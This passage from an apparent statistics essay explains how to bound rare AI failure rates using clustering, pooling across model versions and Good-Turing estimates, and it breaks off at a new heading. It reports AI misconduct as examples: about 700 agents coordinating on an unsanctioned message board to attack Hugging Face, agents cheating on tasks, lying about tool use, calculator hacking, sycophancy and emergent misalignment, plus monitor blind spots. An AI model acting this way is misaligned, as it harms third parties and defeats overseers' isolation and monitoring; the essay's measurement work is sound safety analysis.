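If ρ is 0, the effective sample size is *N*. If ρ is 1, it is *N*/*m*, the number of clusters. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* similarly notes that if all patients at a medical practice were identical, there would be no advantage in measuring more than one.

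Even a small ρ matters when clusters are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* shows that a ρ of 0.01 gives a design effect of 1.09 for clusters of 10, about 2 for clusters of 100 and about 11 for clusters of 1,000. If 100,000 people paste the same prompt from a forum, the same ρ gives a design effect of about 1,000, so their conversations carry about as much information as 100 independent ones.

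AI tests also contain clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors with and without a correction for clustering, using results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats the same mathematics problems in ten languages. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the corrected standard error to the uncorrected one.

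| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | About 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | About 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | About 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives only about a third as much information about the average score.

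### Repeating the same prompt

Researchers can also create clusters by asking a model the same question many times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* gave each of four models 90 prompts and collected 100 replies per prompt at temperature 0, the setting that should make replies least random. Some prompts that produced no failures in three replies produced at least one when the model replied 100 times, so a single reply is weak evidence even about the prompt that produced it.

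But 9,000 replies to 90 prompts are not 9,000 independent tests of how the model handles prompts in general. If ρ were 0.5, the effective sample size would be 90 with one reply per prompt, 171 with 20 and 178 with 100. More replies per prompt could never raise it above 90/ρ, which is 180. The study's estimates likewise improved little after 20 to 50 replies per prompt. Its intervals were calculated by resampling prompts rather than individual replies. According to the study, shared conditions on the server could make even replies to the same prompt depend on each other.

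Suppose all 9,000 replies, 100 per prompt, had been harmless. The upper bound on the failure rate for each prompt would be about 3%. The upper bound on the share of all similar prompts on which the model always fails would be 3.3%, because the test included only 90 prompts. The rule of three with *N* = 9,000 would wrongly give 0.03%.

### Failures that come in bursts

Clustering makes a clean record much easier to obtain by luck. If failures come in bursts of *m*, then *N* interactions contain *Np*/*m* bursts on average. If the bursts start independently of each other, the chance of seeing none is about

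exp(−*Np*/*m*)

This is 5% when *Np*/*m* is about 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3*m*/*N*.

At a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, a record of 10 billion interactions will contain 1,000 failures on average. A record with no failures is practically impossible if they are independent. But if failures come in bursts of 700, the record will contain only 1.4 bursts on average, and the chance of seeing none is 24%.

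| Failures per burst | Upper bound after 10 billion clean interactions | Clean interactions needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 in a billion | 3 million |
| 10 | 3 in a billion | 30 million |
| 700 | 210 in a billion | 2.1 billion |

If bursts differ in size, *m* is their average. Suppose 99 bursts out of 100 consist of a single failure and the other contains 700. The average is then about 8, and the bound is 24/*N*. A developer that had seen only a few bursts would probably estimate the average as 1, because it would not yet have seen a large one.

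Bursts don't change the bound on the number of incidents. A record with no failures is compatible with up to three expected incidents in a second record of the same length, whether each incident contains one failure or 700. However, bursts may contain more failures if the developer runs more agents at once, regardless of how much harm each failure does.

### One failure or 700?

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On July 8, one of them started a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by the end of July 13 about 1,200 agents, including the 700 attackers, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

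METR doesn't give the exact number of agents launched. If it was 30,000, counting each of the 700 attackers as a failure gives a failure rate of 2.3% per agent, while counting the attack once gives one incident per 30,000 agents. Treating these failures as independent gives a 95% interval of about 2.2% to 2.5%, which is far too narrow because a second test of the same size might produce no attack. Based on one incident, the 95% interval for the expected number of such attacks in a test of this size is 0.03 to 5.6.

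The attack should therefore count as one failure in an estimate of how often such attacks start. The figure of 700 is useful for estimating how many agents join once an attack is under way. About 58% of the agents on the board joined. But they were all on the same board, so that percentage is a poor guide to what would happen on another one, where the early messages might discourage an attack.

There is direct evidence that the agents influenced each other. METR examined the runs of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. New agents that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11 also found the board and joined, so a fresh batch was not an independent sample.

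The agents would have had something in common even without the messages. Those that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake, and some had identical tasks. Most of the agents' activity also seems to have come from one set of weights. Greenblatt (2026) writes that an unreleased internal model was the main one involved, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

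The count would be higher if it included every unsanctioned message board. METR found that agents had set up another, less active board about five hours earlier, and Greenblatt mentions that, according to OpenAI, agents had used unsanctioned boards in training since May.

### Choosing ρ when there are no failures

Nobody can estimate ρ from a record without failures. The estimate compares the variation between clusters with the total variation, and both are zero when every outcome is zero. A system whose failures are independent and one whose failures always come in bursts of 700 can both produce a record with no failures.

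Health surveys have the same difficulty. CDC's *Reliability of Estimates*, a guide to an American health survey, calculates the effective sample size for a measured rate *p̂* as

effective sample size = *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / Var(*p̂*)

where the variance in the denominator takes clustering into account. If nobody in the sample has the disease, this is zero divided by zero. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, tell analysts to use the actual sample size in that case and flag the estimate for a statistician to review. Using the actual sample size amounts to assuming that ρ is zero, which would be reckless for AI agents that can exchange messages.

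Researchers can instead take ρ from a study of a similar problem. *A large seroprevalence survey of brucellosis in cattle herds* describes a plan to test about 13 farms in each local area of northern Nigeria. An earlier study of the disease had found a ρ of 0.09, and the researchers raised it to 0.15 to allow for their more complicated sampling. This gave a design effect of 2.8 and increased the required sample from 93 herds to 261.

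An AI developer could similarly measure how often more common failures, such as lies about tool use, recur with the same user or prompt. But *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* warns that for yes-or-no outcomes ρ depends on how common the outcome is, and that estimates from few clusters are often very imprecise. Common and rare failures may also have different causes. A model may lie about its tools in unrelated conversations, but attack a company only when other agents have already begun to do so. A ρ estimated from the lies would then be much too low for the attacks.

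The developer can show how the bound changes with ρ, including its value when ρ is 1. That value requires no estimate of ρ, but the clusters have to be independent of one another.

### Methods for clustered data

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which take the correlation directly from the data:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *n* is the number of questions, *s*ᵢ is the score on question *i* and *s̄* is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. If a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The software library *evalci* (2026) makes this correction for AI tests, including those with repeated answers to the same question.

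When a record contains no failures, every score equals the average, so the clustered standard error is zero. The cluster bootstrap fails for the same reason. An analyst repeatedly draws whole clusters at random from the data, with replacement, and measures how much the failure rate varies across the samples. None of these samples contains a failure either, so the estimated variation is also zero. Both methods are still useful for more common failures, and a developer might borrow ρ from those.

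They also need many clusters. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) simulated one kind of cluster bootstrap for a measure similar to ρ. With 25 clusters, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time, compared with 93% with 200 clusters.

A beta-binomial model can give a bound from a clean record if the analyst supplies ρ. In this model, each cluster has its own failure rate, and these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average failure rate is α/(α + β). *Two-stage lot quality assurance sampling framework for monitoring and evaluation*, which uses the model for surveys of tropical diseases, gives the correlation as

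ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

The chance that a cluster of *m* interactions contains no failure is the product of (β + *i*)/(α + β + *i*) for *i* from 0 to *m* − 1. An analyst who has chosen ρ can then find the average failure rate at which there is a 5% chance that no cluster contains a failure.

Counting users instead of conversations is simpler. Suppose a service has 20 million users with 50 conversations each, and none of the billion conversations shows a failure. The upper bound on the share of users who experience a failure is 3 in 20 million, however strongly each user's conversations are correlated. If all 50 conversations of an affected user could fail, the bound per conversation is also 3 in 20 million, which is 50 times the bound for independent conversations. This works only if the users are independent. If thousands of them copy a jailbreak from the same forum, the developer has to count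 them as one cluster.

### The hypothetical assistant's clustered opportunities

Suppose the assistant's 1,000 opportunities came from 20 groups of people, each of which discussed one plan in 50 conversations. The monitor read a random 10% of all conversations, so the 100 opportunities it read form 20 clusters of about five. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, or 3, and the effective sample size is 33. The exact upper bound on the rate of flagged failures is then 8.6%, and dividing by the monitor's sensitivity of 50% gives an upper bound of 17% on the rate of all failures.

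| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound on the failure rate per opportunity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 71 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33 | 17% |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 28% |

The 17% is approximate because the design effect corrects a variance, whereas the chance of a clean record depends on how failures are distributed within the clusters. A beta-binomial model with the same ρ gives a bound of 13%. Both calculations assume that the monitor tends to catch or miss a cluster's failures together, which is plausible if the cluster's conversations resemble each other. If the monitor's misses were independent, the flagged failures would have a ρ of only about 0.25, and the design effect would give a bound of 12%.

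If one conversation in 10 million is an opportunity, a bound of 17% on the failure rate per opportunity corresponds to 17 catastrophes per billion conversations, up from 6. That would be about 170 a year, although several of these conversations could contribute to the same attack.

Reading more conversations from the same 20 groups would hardly lower the bound. If the monitor read all 1,000 opportunities, the design effect would rise to 25.5 and the effective sample size would rise only to 39, which gives a bound of 15%. Reading 1,000 opportunities from 200 groups, five from each, would lower the bound to 1.8%.

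## Whether evidence carries over from one model version to the next

The 17% bound for the hypothetical assistant assumes that the assistant stayed the same all year. A model version is a fixed set of weights plus its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and safeguards. Changing any of these may change the failure rate. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT, about one every ten weeks.

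A popular service can handle billions of conversations in ten weeks, but very few of them may present an opportunity for a catastrophe. If a harm takes six months to surface, the developer will already have replaced the version that caused it. The current version's data are therefore relevant but scarce. Adding data from earlier versions lengthens the record, but the resulting bound on the failure rate is valid only if that rate is the same across versions.

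### Counting old data at a discount

Suppose the current version has completed *N* = 1 million interactions and an earlier version completed *N*₀ = 9 million, both without a failure. Without pooling, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*N*, or 3 in a million. With full pooling, it is 3/(*N* + *N*₀), or 0.3 in a million.

Ibrahim and Chen proposed a compromise in 2000, the power prior. A prior is a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate is before the current data come in. The analyst starts with an initial distribution π₀(*p*), which often treats all rates as equally plausible, and multiplies it by the probability of the old data raised to a power *a* between 0 and 1. For an old record without failures, this gives

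prior(*p*) ∝ π₀(*p*) × [(1 − *p*)^*N*₀]^*a* = π₀(*p*) × (1 − *p*)^(*a* × *N*₀)

Each old interaction then counts as a fraction *a* of a current one, and the upper bound is about

3/(*N* + *a* × *N*₀)

A weight of 0 discards the old data and a weight of 1 treats them like current data, as *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) explains. At a weight of 0.5, the 9 million old interactions count as 4.5 million, and the bound is 0.55 per million.

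If the record is clean and the current version fails at most *F* times as often as the old one, the old failure rate was at least *p*/*F*, so each old interaction counts as at least about 1/*F* of a current one. A weight of 0.5 is therefore justified if the developer is sure that the current version fails at most twice as often. If it could fail ten times as often, the weight should be 0.1.

The discount also applies to failures. If the old version failed four times in a million interactions and the new one has not failed in a million, full pooling gives an upper bound of 4.6 in a million on the new version's failure rate. Ignoring the old version lowers the bound to 3 in a million. A developer with a bad record therefore has an incentive to call its latest release a new system.

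The software package *hdbayes* (2025) accepts a separate weight for each old dataset, so a developer could discount data from last year's model version more than data from last month's. *Hi3+3* (2020), a design for drug trials that look for a safe dose, varies the weight by dose. Similarly, a developer that had retrained a model only on chemistry could discount the old chemistry conversations most heavily.

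### Choosing the weight

A fixed weight can be much too generous when the old record is very long. *ANPP* (2024), which adapts the power prior to trials with several old datasets, notes that Chen and Ibrahim linked the weight to the variation between datasets in 2006. For averages that follow a bell curve, with one old version and one new, the weight that matches a given variation is

*a* = 1/(1 + 2τ²*N*₀/σ²)

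where σ² is the variance of a single observation and τ² is the variance of the true rates between versions. As *N*₀ grows, *a* × *N*₀ approaches σ²/(2τ²) and never exceeds it. For a failure with an average rate of 1 in 1,000 and a standard deviation between versions of half that, the old record is worth at most about 2,000 current interactions. At half weight, a log of 10 billion would count as 5 billion.

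Analysts can also try to learn the weight from the data. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) cites a proof that, for a broad class of models, the learned weight approaches zero as the data grow if the old and current data differ at all. Two versions of an AI model will almost always differ slightly in their rates of common failures, so with enough data this method would discard the old record even if it is still useful.

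*Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that the learned weight stays below 1 even when the datasets agree perfectly. If an analyst has two equally long records without failures and initially considers all weights and all failure rates equally plausible, the average weight starts at 0.5. The records raise it no higher than about 0.63, however long they are. The final weight therefore depends mostly on what the analyst assumed at the start.

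### Learning how much versions differ

A hierarchical model treats each version's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution and estimates its average and spread from all the versions together. If the rates have been similar, the model pulls the estimate for a new version close to the average. If they have varied widely, the estimate depends mostly on the new version's own data. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) report that experts have advocated such models for safety systems in the nuclear industry, but object that an assessor has to specify beliefs about the spread beforehand and that it is hard to show that software systems are similar enough to belong in one model.

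For a failure that no version has shown, the data can't reveal the spread. Suppose five versions have each handled 2 billion conversations without a serious failure. There are at least two explanations:

- All versions share a failure rate of 1 in 100 billion. The chance of 10 billion clean conversations is then 90%.
- One version in 50 fails once in a million conversations, and the other 49 never fail. The chance that all five versions are among the safe ones is 0.98⁵, which is also 90%.

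The record fits both equally well, and both give the sixth version a 2% chance of failing at least once in its 2 billion conversations. But if the versions share a rate, a sixth version that fails will almost always fail only once, whereas a bad version would fail about 2,000 times.

More conversations with the same five versions would not help, because the sample would still be five versions. If each version is an independent draw, five clean versions give an exact 95% upper bound of 45% on the share of versions that are dangerous. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 clean versions, or about 12 years at five versions a year.

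### How much measured rates have changed

The best evidence that data carry over comes from failures common enough for their rates to be measured. In Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT data, the previous model's failure rates were hard to improve on as a forecast of the new model's, and rates often changed less between models than from one week to the next.

Some rates still changed a lot between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Lying about tools and calculator hacking each became about 3.2 times as common, and support for extremist causes became about five times as common, although the GPT-5.2 sample contained only about two extremist replies. There is no direct evidence that the same factors apply to a failure nobody has seen, but if they did, old data should be given a weight of between 0.2 and 0.3. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, so finding no failures in GPT-5 would have provided little evidence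 about it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One update to GPT-4o lasted only a few days. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI clearly saw the problem by Sunday. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the sycophancy and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

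Before release, the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, and the offline evaluations were generally positive. But none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, and the A/B test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage, which flattery can improve. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

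A larger A/B test with the same measures would only have shown more precisely that users liked the model. The update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback and memory, that had each looked beneficial separately. OpenAI initially thought the combination may have weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Evidence that each change is safe on its own may therefore not carry over to a version that contains all of them.

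### Small changes that have large effects

Further training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as questions about its wishes or about how to make money. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

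The size of the effect depends on how the training is done. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studied it in Qwen2.5, a family of open models, using LoRA. This method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, with a higher "rank" meaning more of them. As the rank increased, the share of misaligned answers among coherent prose replies fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. Training all the model's weights on insecure code gave at most 1.8%, even when a prompt made the model answer mostly in prose. A developer therefore can't assume that training fewer weights is safer. The pattern appeared in the version with 32 billion weights but not in smaller ones, so evidence about the training method may not carry over between models either.

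Some information carries over after fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that misalignment varied between questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. A developer could use this to decide which questions to test first. But a failure rate near zero before fine-tuning does not limit how high the rate could be afterwards.

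### Versions that customers create

Businesses build products on a developer's model by adding their own system prompts, tools and sometimes fine-tuning. Each combination is a separate version, though the developer may consider them all one model. A note from the operator stopped the attacks in Anthropic's replays, so a customer who deletes a sentence from a prompt may change the failure rate considerably. Giving the model new tools is an even larger change. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that forecasts would hold after an abrupt change in a model's capabilities.

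A customer can test its own version before release. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, runs simulated conversations with its customer service agents. A batch of 100 takes less than ten minutes. The tests revealed failed tool calls and, in one case, that the setup lacked the component that interprets the model's tool calls. Tools that could change anything return made-up results, so the tests don't cover what the real tools would do. Even if they did, 100 clean conversations would only give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate.

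Having many customers makes it possible to learn something about how failure rates vary across setups. For example, 10,000 customers might each have a different setup and 100,000 conversations, with perfect monitoring finding no failures. A setup that failed more than once in 10,000 conversations would almost certainly have shown a failure. If the setups are independent draws, the rule of three therefore limits the share of setups with a rate that high to 3 in 10,000. For any one customer's setup, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000 conversations. However, all the setups run on the same weights, so when the developer replaces the model, all 10,000 change at once.

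### How safety engineers treat changed software

Engineers who certify trains, cars and reactors faced this problem long before AI developers did. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, allows operators to argue that a component is "proven in use". According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), the standard accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* notes that even then, the argument can't replace other requirements, such as calculating the rate of dangerous hardware failures.

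In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls that the US nuclear regulator asked him to evaluate one company's claim that its software was suitable for new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. In the same discussion, Ladkin (2013) describes a German committee's attempt to write better "proven in use" conditions for software. The future use would have to match the recorded past use in all relevant statistical properties, and the records would have to be accurate.

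AI models rarely meet such conditions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires reliability tests to be run on the same software version that the claim covers. For conventional software, it says that models of how failures decline as engineers fix bugs may give some confidence in a new version. For machine learning components, it says data from earlier versions is probably unusable, because nobody can explain well enough how the components work.

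Salako and colleagues think the identical-system rule is too strict. They write that small changes can make a system much less reliable but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though less so. They ask how strong the reasons are for believing the new system is no worse. A good reason is that engineers have added an independent safety monitor and changed nothing else, because the new system then fails only where the old one would also have failed. An AI developer could use this argument after adding a filter to an unchanged model, but not after retraining the model.

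Littlewood and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to turn such a belief into a bound. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the worst result compatible with them. In the table, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure rate was at most 1 in 1,000. The columns show how sure the assessor is that the new system is no worse, and the entries are the highest expected failure rates for the new system.

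| Clean tests of the new system | 90% sure | 99% sure | Certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Without tests, a 10% doubt greatly raises the estimated failure rate, because the new system might fail every time. Ten clean tests make such a system unlikely. But no number of clean tests can lower the estimate below 0.1%, because the assessor's stated beliefs include no chance that the old system's failure rate was lower than that.

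A common shortcut is to use the distribution of plausible failure rates for the old system as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues show that this is too optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse than the old one. An improvement could turn very unreliable systems into moderately unreliable ones, which tests are less likely to expose. In one of their examples, the expected failure rate after 100,000 tests without a failure could be as high as 2.6 in 100,000, whereas the shortcut gives 0.9.

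A longer safety record for the old system can reduce confidence in the new one. Salako and colleagues show this with numbers from a self-driving car that moves to a second city. For an assessor who is 95% sure that the second city is no more dangerous, the record from the first city is most useful at about 460 million miles without a fatality. Beyond that point, more miles make it more likely that the car was nearly perfect in the first city. In the worst case, the assessor's 5% doubt applies to exactly this situation, because a nearly perfect record is hard to match. A developer with 10 billion clean conversations would likewise need a strong argument that the next version is just as good.

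Old evidence may therefore replace only a little new evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones, a weight of 0.12. The car's software doesn't change, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

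Developers can also limit harm while they collect evidence on the new version. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe "confidence bootstrapping", a method by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini. The operator starts with a small deployment and expands it in stages, each time using the failure-free record so far to predict safe operation over a limited future period.

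In a simple version for AI, each stage would add 10% to the total number of clean interactions. If the failure rate were at the upper bound of 3/*N*, each stage would produce 0.3 failures on average. Growing from a million interactions to a billion this way takes 73 stages. At one stage a day, that would take up all the time between releases for a developer that releases five versions a year.

### The hypothetical assistant's current version

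Suppose the assistant went through five versions during the year, each with equal traffic, so that only 20 of the 100 opportunities the monitor read came from the current version. The design effect is still 3, and the monitor still catches half of all failures.

| Weight of old data | Opportunities counted | Effective sample size | Upper bound on the failure rate per opportunity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
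| 0 (no pooling) | 20 | 6.7 | 72% |
| 0.12 | 29.6 | 9.9 | 52% |
| 0.2 | 36 | 12 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 20 | 28% |
| 1 (full pooling) | 100 | 33 | 17% |

With one opportunity per 10 million conversations, the bound on the catastrophe rate is 72 in a billion conversations without pooling and 28 in a billion at half weight. Half weight assumes that the current version is at most twice as likely as its predecessors to misuse an opportunity, but the assistant's record contains no evidence for this. A sixth version will have had no opportunities of its own on the day it is released. The bound on its chance of misusing an opportunity will then be 33% if all the old data count half, and there will be no bound without pooling.

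The developer can get better evidence by reusing the old situations instead of the old outcomes. If it can find the 100 opportunities in its logs, it can have the new version answer the same messages, as OpenAI does in its simulations. If people then check every reply and find no failure, the upper bound is 8.6%, and the developer doesn't have to assume the versions are alike. This works for harm that a single reply can cause. For an agent, the developer would also have to simulate everything the new version might do next.

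## Failure types nobody has defined in advance

A monitor that hasn't been set up to detect a certain type of failure may have zero sensitivity to it, in which case the count stays at zero however often the failure happens.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, describes silent failures, during which all existing measurements stay normal. People discover them only when they add a new measurement, read the outputs directly or notice harm elsewhere. For example, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and no part of the system checked the chatbot's claims against actual policies. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 public incidents as silent. The true share could be quite different, because the sample is small and excludes failures that nobody discovered.

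### Defining a type after seeing a case

When somebody notices a strange conversation, the developer may define a new type of failure around it and calculate its rate from the same logs. This estimate will usually be too high. Suppose there are 1,000 unknown types of failure, each with a rate of 1 in 100 billion interactions. After a billion interactions, about ten of them will have occurred, once each. The developer would estimate the rate of each of these ten at one in a billion, which is 100 times too high, and wouldn't know that the other 990 existed.

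The developer can avoid this bias by using the first case only to define the type and then counting cases in later data. It should also fix the definition before counting. If an agent deletes a customer's database after misreading a date, the developer could call the type "misread dates" or "databases deleted because of a misread date", and the first will have a much higher rate.

The ten inflated estimates add up to 10 in a billion, the correct combined rate for all 1,000 types. An analyst can therefore estimate the combined rate of unknown types even though most of them never appear in the data.

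### The Good-Turing estimate

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many animals belong to species they haven't yet found. The standard solution comes from wartime codebreaking. According to *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire, 2000), Alan Turing developed it while working on Enigma, the German navy's encryption machine. The machine's operators picked three-letter sequences from a book, and Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the next sequence had been used before. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

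The quantity to estimate is the missing mass, the probability that the next observation belongs to a type not seen so far. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that an observation belongs to type *i*. The chance that this type is absent from *n* independent observations is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ

The expected number of types that appear exactly once is

Σ *n* × *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

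Dividing this by *n* gives Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 observations. One observation makes little difference when *n* is large, so

missing mass ≈ (types seen once) / *n*

On average, this overestimates the missing mass by at most 1/*n*. If an analyst removes one observation from the data, its type will be missing from the rest only if that type was seen once. The share of observations whose type was seen once is therefore a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new type.

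Suppose reviewers have confirmed 10,000 misbehaviors, and 40 types appear exactly once. The missing mass is then about 40/10,000, or 0.4%, so roughly one in 250 further misbehaviors will be of an unseen type. If the 10,000 cases came from 10 million interactions, misbehaviors of unseen types occur in about 4 of every million interactions.

### How precise the estimate is

McAllester and Schapire proved an upper bound that holds whatever the probabilities of the types. With probability at least 1 − δ,

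missing mass ≤ (types seen once)/*n* + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/*n*)

For 10,000 confirmed misbehaviors and 95% confidence, the second term (the margin) is 9.2 percentage points, so the upper bound is 9.6%, or 24 times the estimate of 0.4%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a tighter bound of 5.5%, based on a result McAllester and Ortiz published in 2003. At a given confidence level, the margin in both formulas depends only on *n*, the number of confirmed misbehaviors. Reducing it to 0.1 percentage points would require about 26 million confirmed misbehaviors, even with the tighter formula.

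These bounds are wide because they have to cover the worst possible distribution. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error can be as high as about 0.61/*n*, which is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 observations. The error is that large when most types have appeared about once. With only 40 types seen once among 10,000 misbehaviors, it is probably much smaller. Treating the 40 as an ordinary count of rare events gives a 95% upper bound of 52, which corresponds to an average missing mass of about 0.5%.

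If no type appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, but the same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, which is the rule of three applied to all unseen types together. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no method can guarantee a small percentage error in the missing mass for every distribution.

A developer that checks the missing mass repeatedly and stops testing when it looks low enough needs a bound that holds at every look. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, constructed one from an imaginary bet. A gambler with $1 bets against the claim that the missing mass is at least *u*. Each test session multiplies the gambler's money by

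1 + λ(*u* − *X*)

where *X* is 1 if the session produces a new type of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. A gambler who does reach $20 therefore has good evidence that the claim is false.

With λ = 1 and *n* sessions without a new type, the gambler has (1 + *u*)ⁿ dollars. This reaches $20 when *u* is about 3/*n*. In practice, the first sessions produce many new types and would ruin a gambler who bet heavily from the start. Li and colleagues therefore divide the initial dollar among bets of different sizes that start at different sessions. This raises the bound somewhat, but the developer can check it after every session. On records of real coding agents, the bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated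 checks, and even tighter than one valid for only a single check.

### Predicting how many new types will appear

The missing mass is the chance that the next observation is of a new type. A developer may also want to know how many new types to expect over the next year. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) uses a similar question from the early 1940s as its example. The naturalist Corbet had trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. He wanted to know how many new species he would find in another two years.

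Let *t* be the size of the new sample relative to the old one, and let λᵢ be the average number of times that type *i* appears in a sample of the old size. The chance that the type is absent from the old sample but present in the new one is about

exp(−λᵢ) × [1 − exp(−λᵢ*t*)]

Expanding the bracket gives λᵢ*t* − (λᵢ*t*)²/2 + (λᵢ*t*)³/6 and so on. Multiplied by exp(−λᵢ), each term contains the probability that the type appears exactly once, twice or three times in the old sample. An analyst can replace the sums of these probabilities with the observed counts, where *f*ₖ is the number of types seen *k* times. The result is the formula that Good and Toulmin published in 1956:

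new types ≈ *f*₁*t* − *f*₂*t*² + *f*₃*t*³ − …

For Corbet's next two years, *t* is 1, and the formula gives 118 − 74 + 44 − …, or 75 new species. If 20 types of AI misbehavior had appeared twice in the earlier example, another 1,000 misbehaviors (*t* = 0.1) would reveal about 3.8 new types.

The formula becomes unreliable when the new sample is larger than the old one, because the powers of *t* grow quickly. For four more years of trapping (*t* = 2), it predicts 8,388 new species from Corbet's table of 435 species. Leaving out the table's last entry, six species he had caught 15 times each, changes the prediction to −188,220.

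Orlitsky and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over many such points, so that the errors largely cancel. This allows predictions for *t* up to some multiple of log *n*, and they proved that no method can predict further for every distribution. The natural logarithm is 9.2 for 10,000 and 23 for 10 billion, so a record a million times longer extends the range only about 2.5-fold.

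Accuracy also improves more slowly the further ahead the prediction goes. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) shows that the best method's squared error shrinks roughly as *n*^(−2/(*t* + 1)) when *t* is above 1. Ten times as much data reduces that error by a factor of 4.6 for *t* = 2, but only 1.6 for *t* = 9.

A single AI transcript can contain several types of misbehavior that tend to occur together. This dependence is not a serious problem for predictions up to *t* = 1. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) finds that the Good-Toulmin formula remains close to the best possible in that range even when types depend on each other.

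### Experience from software testing

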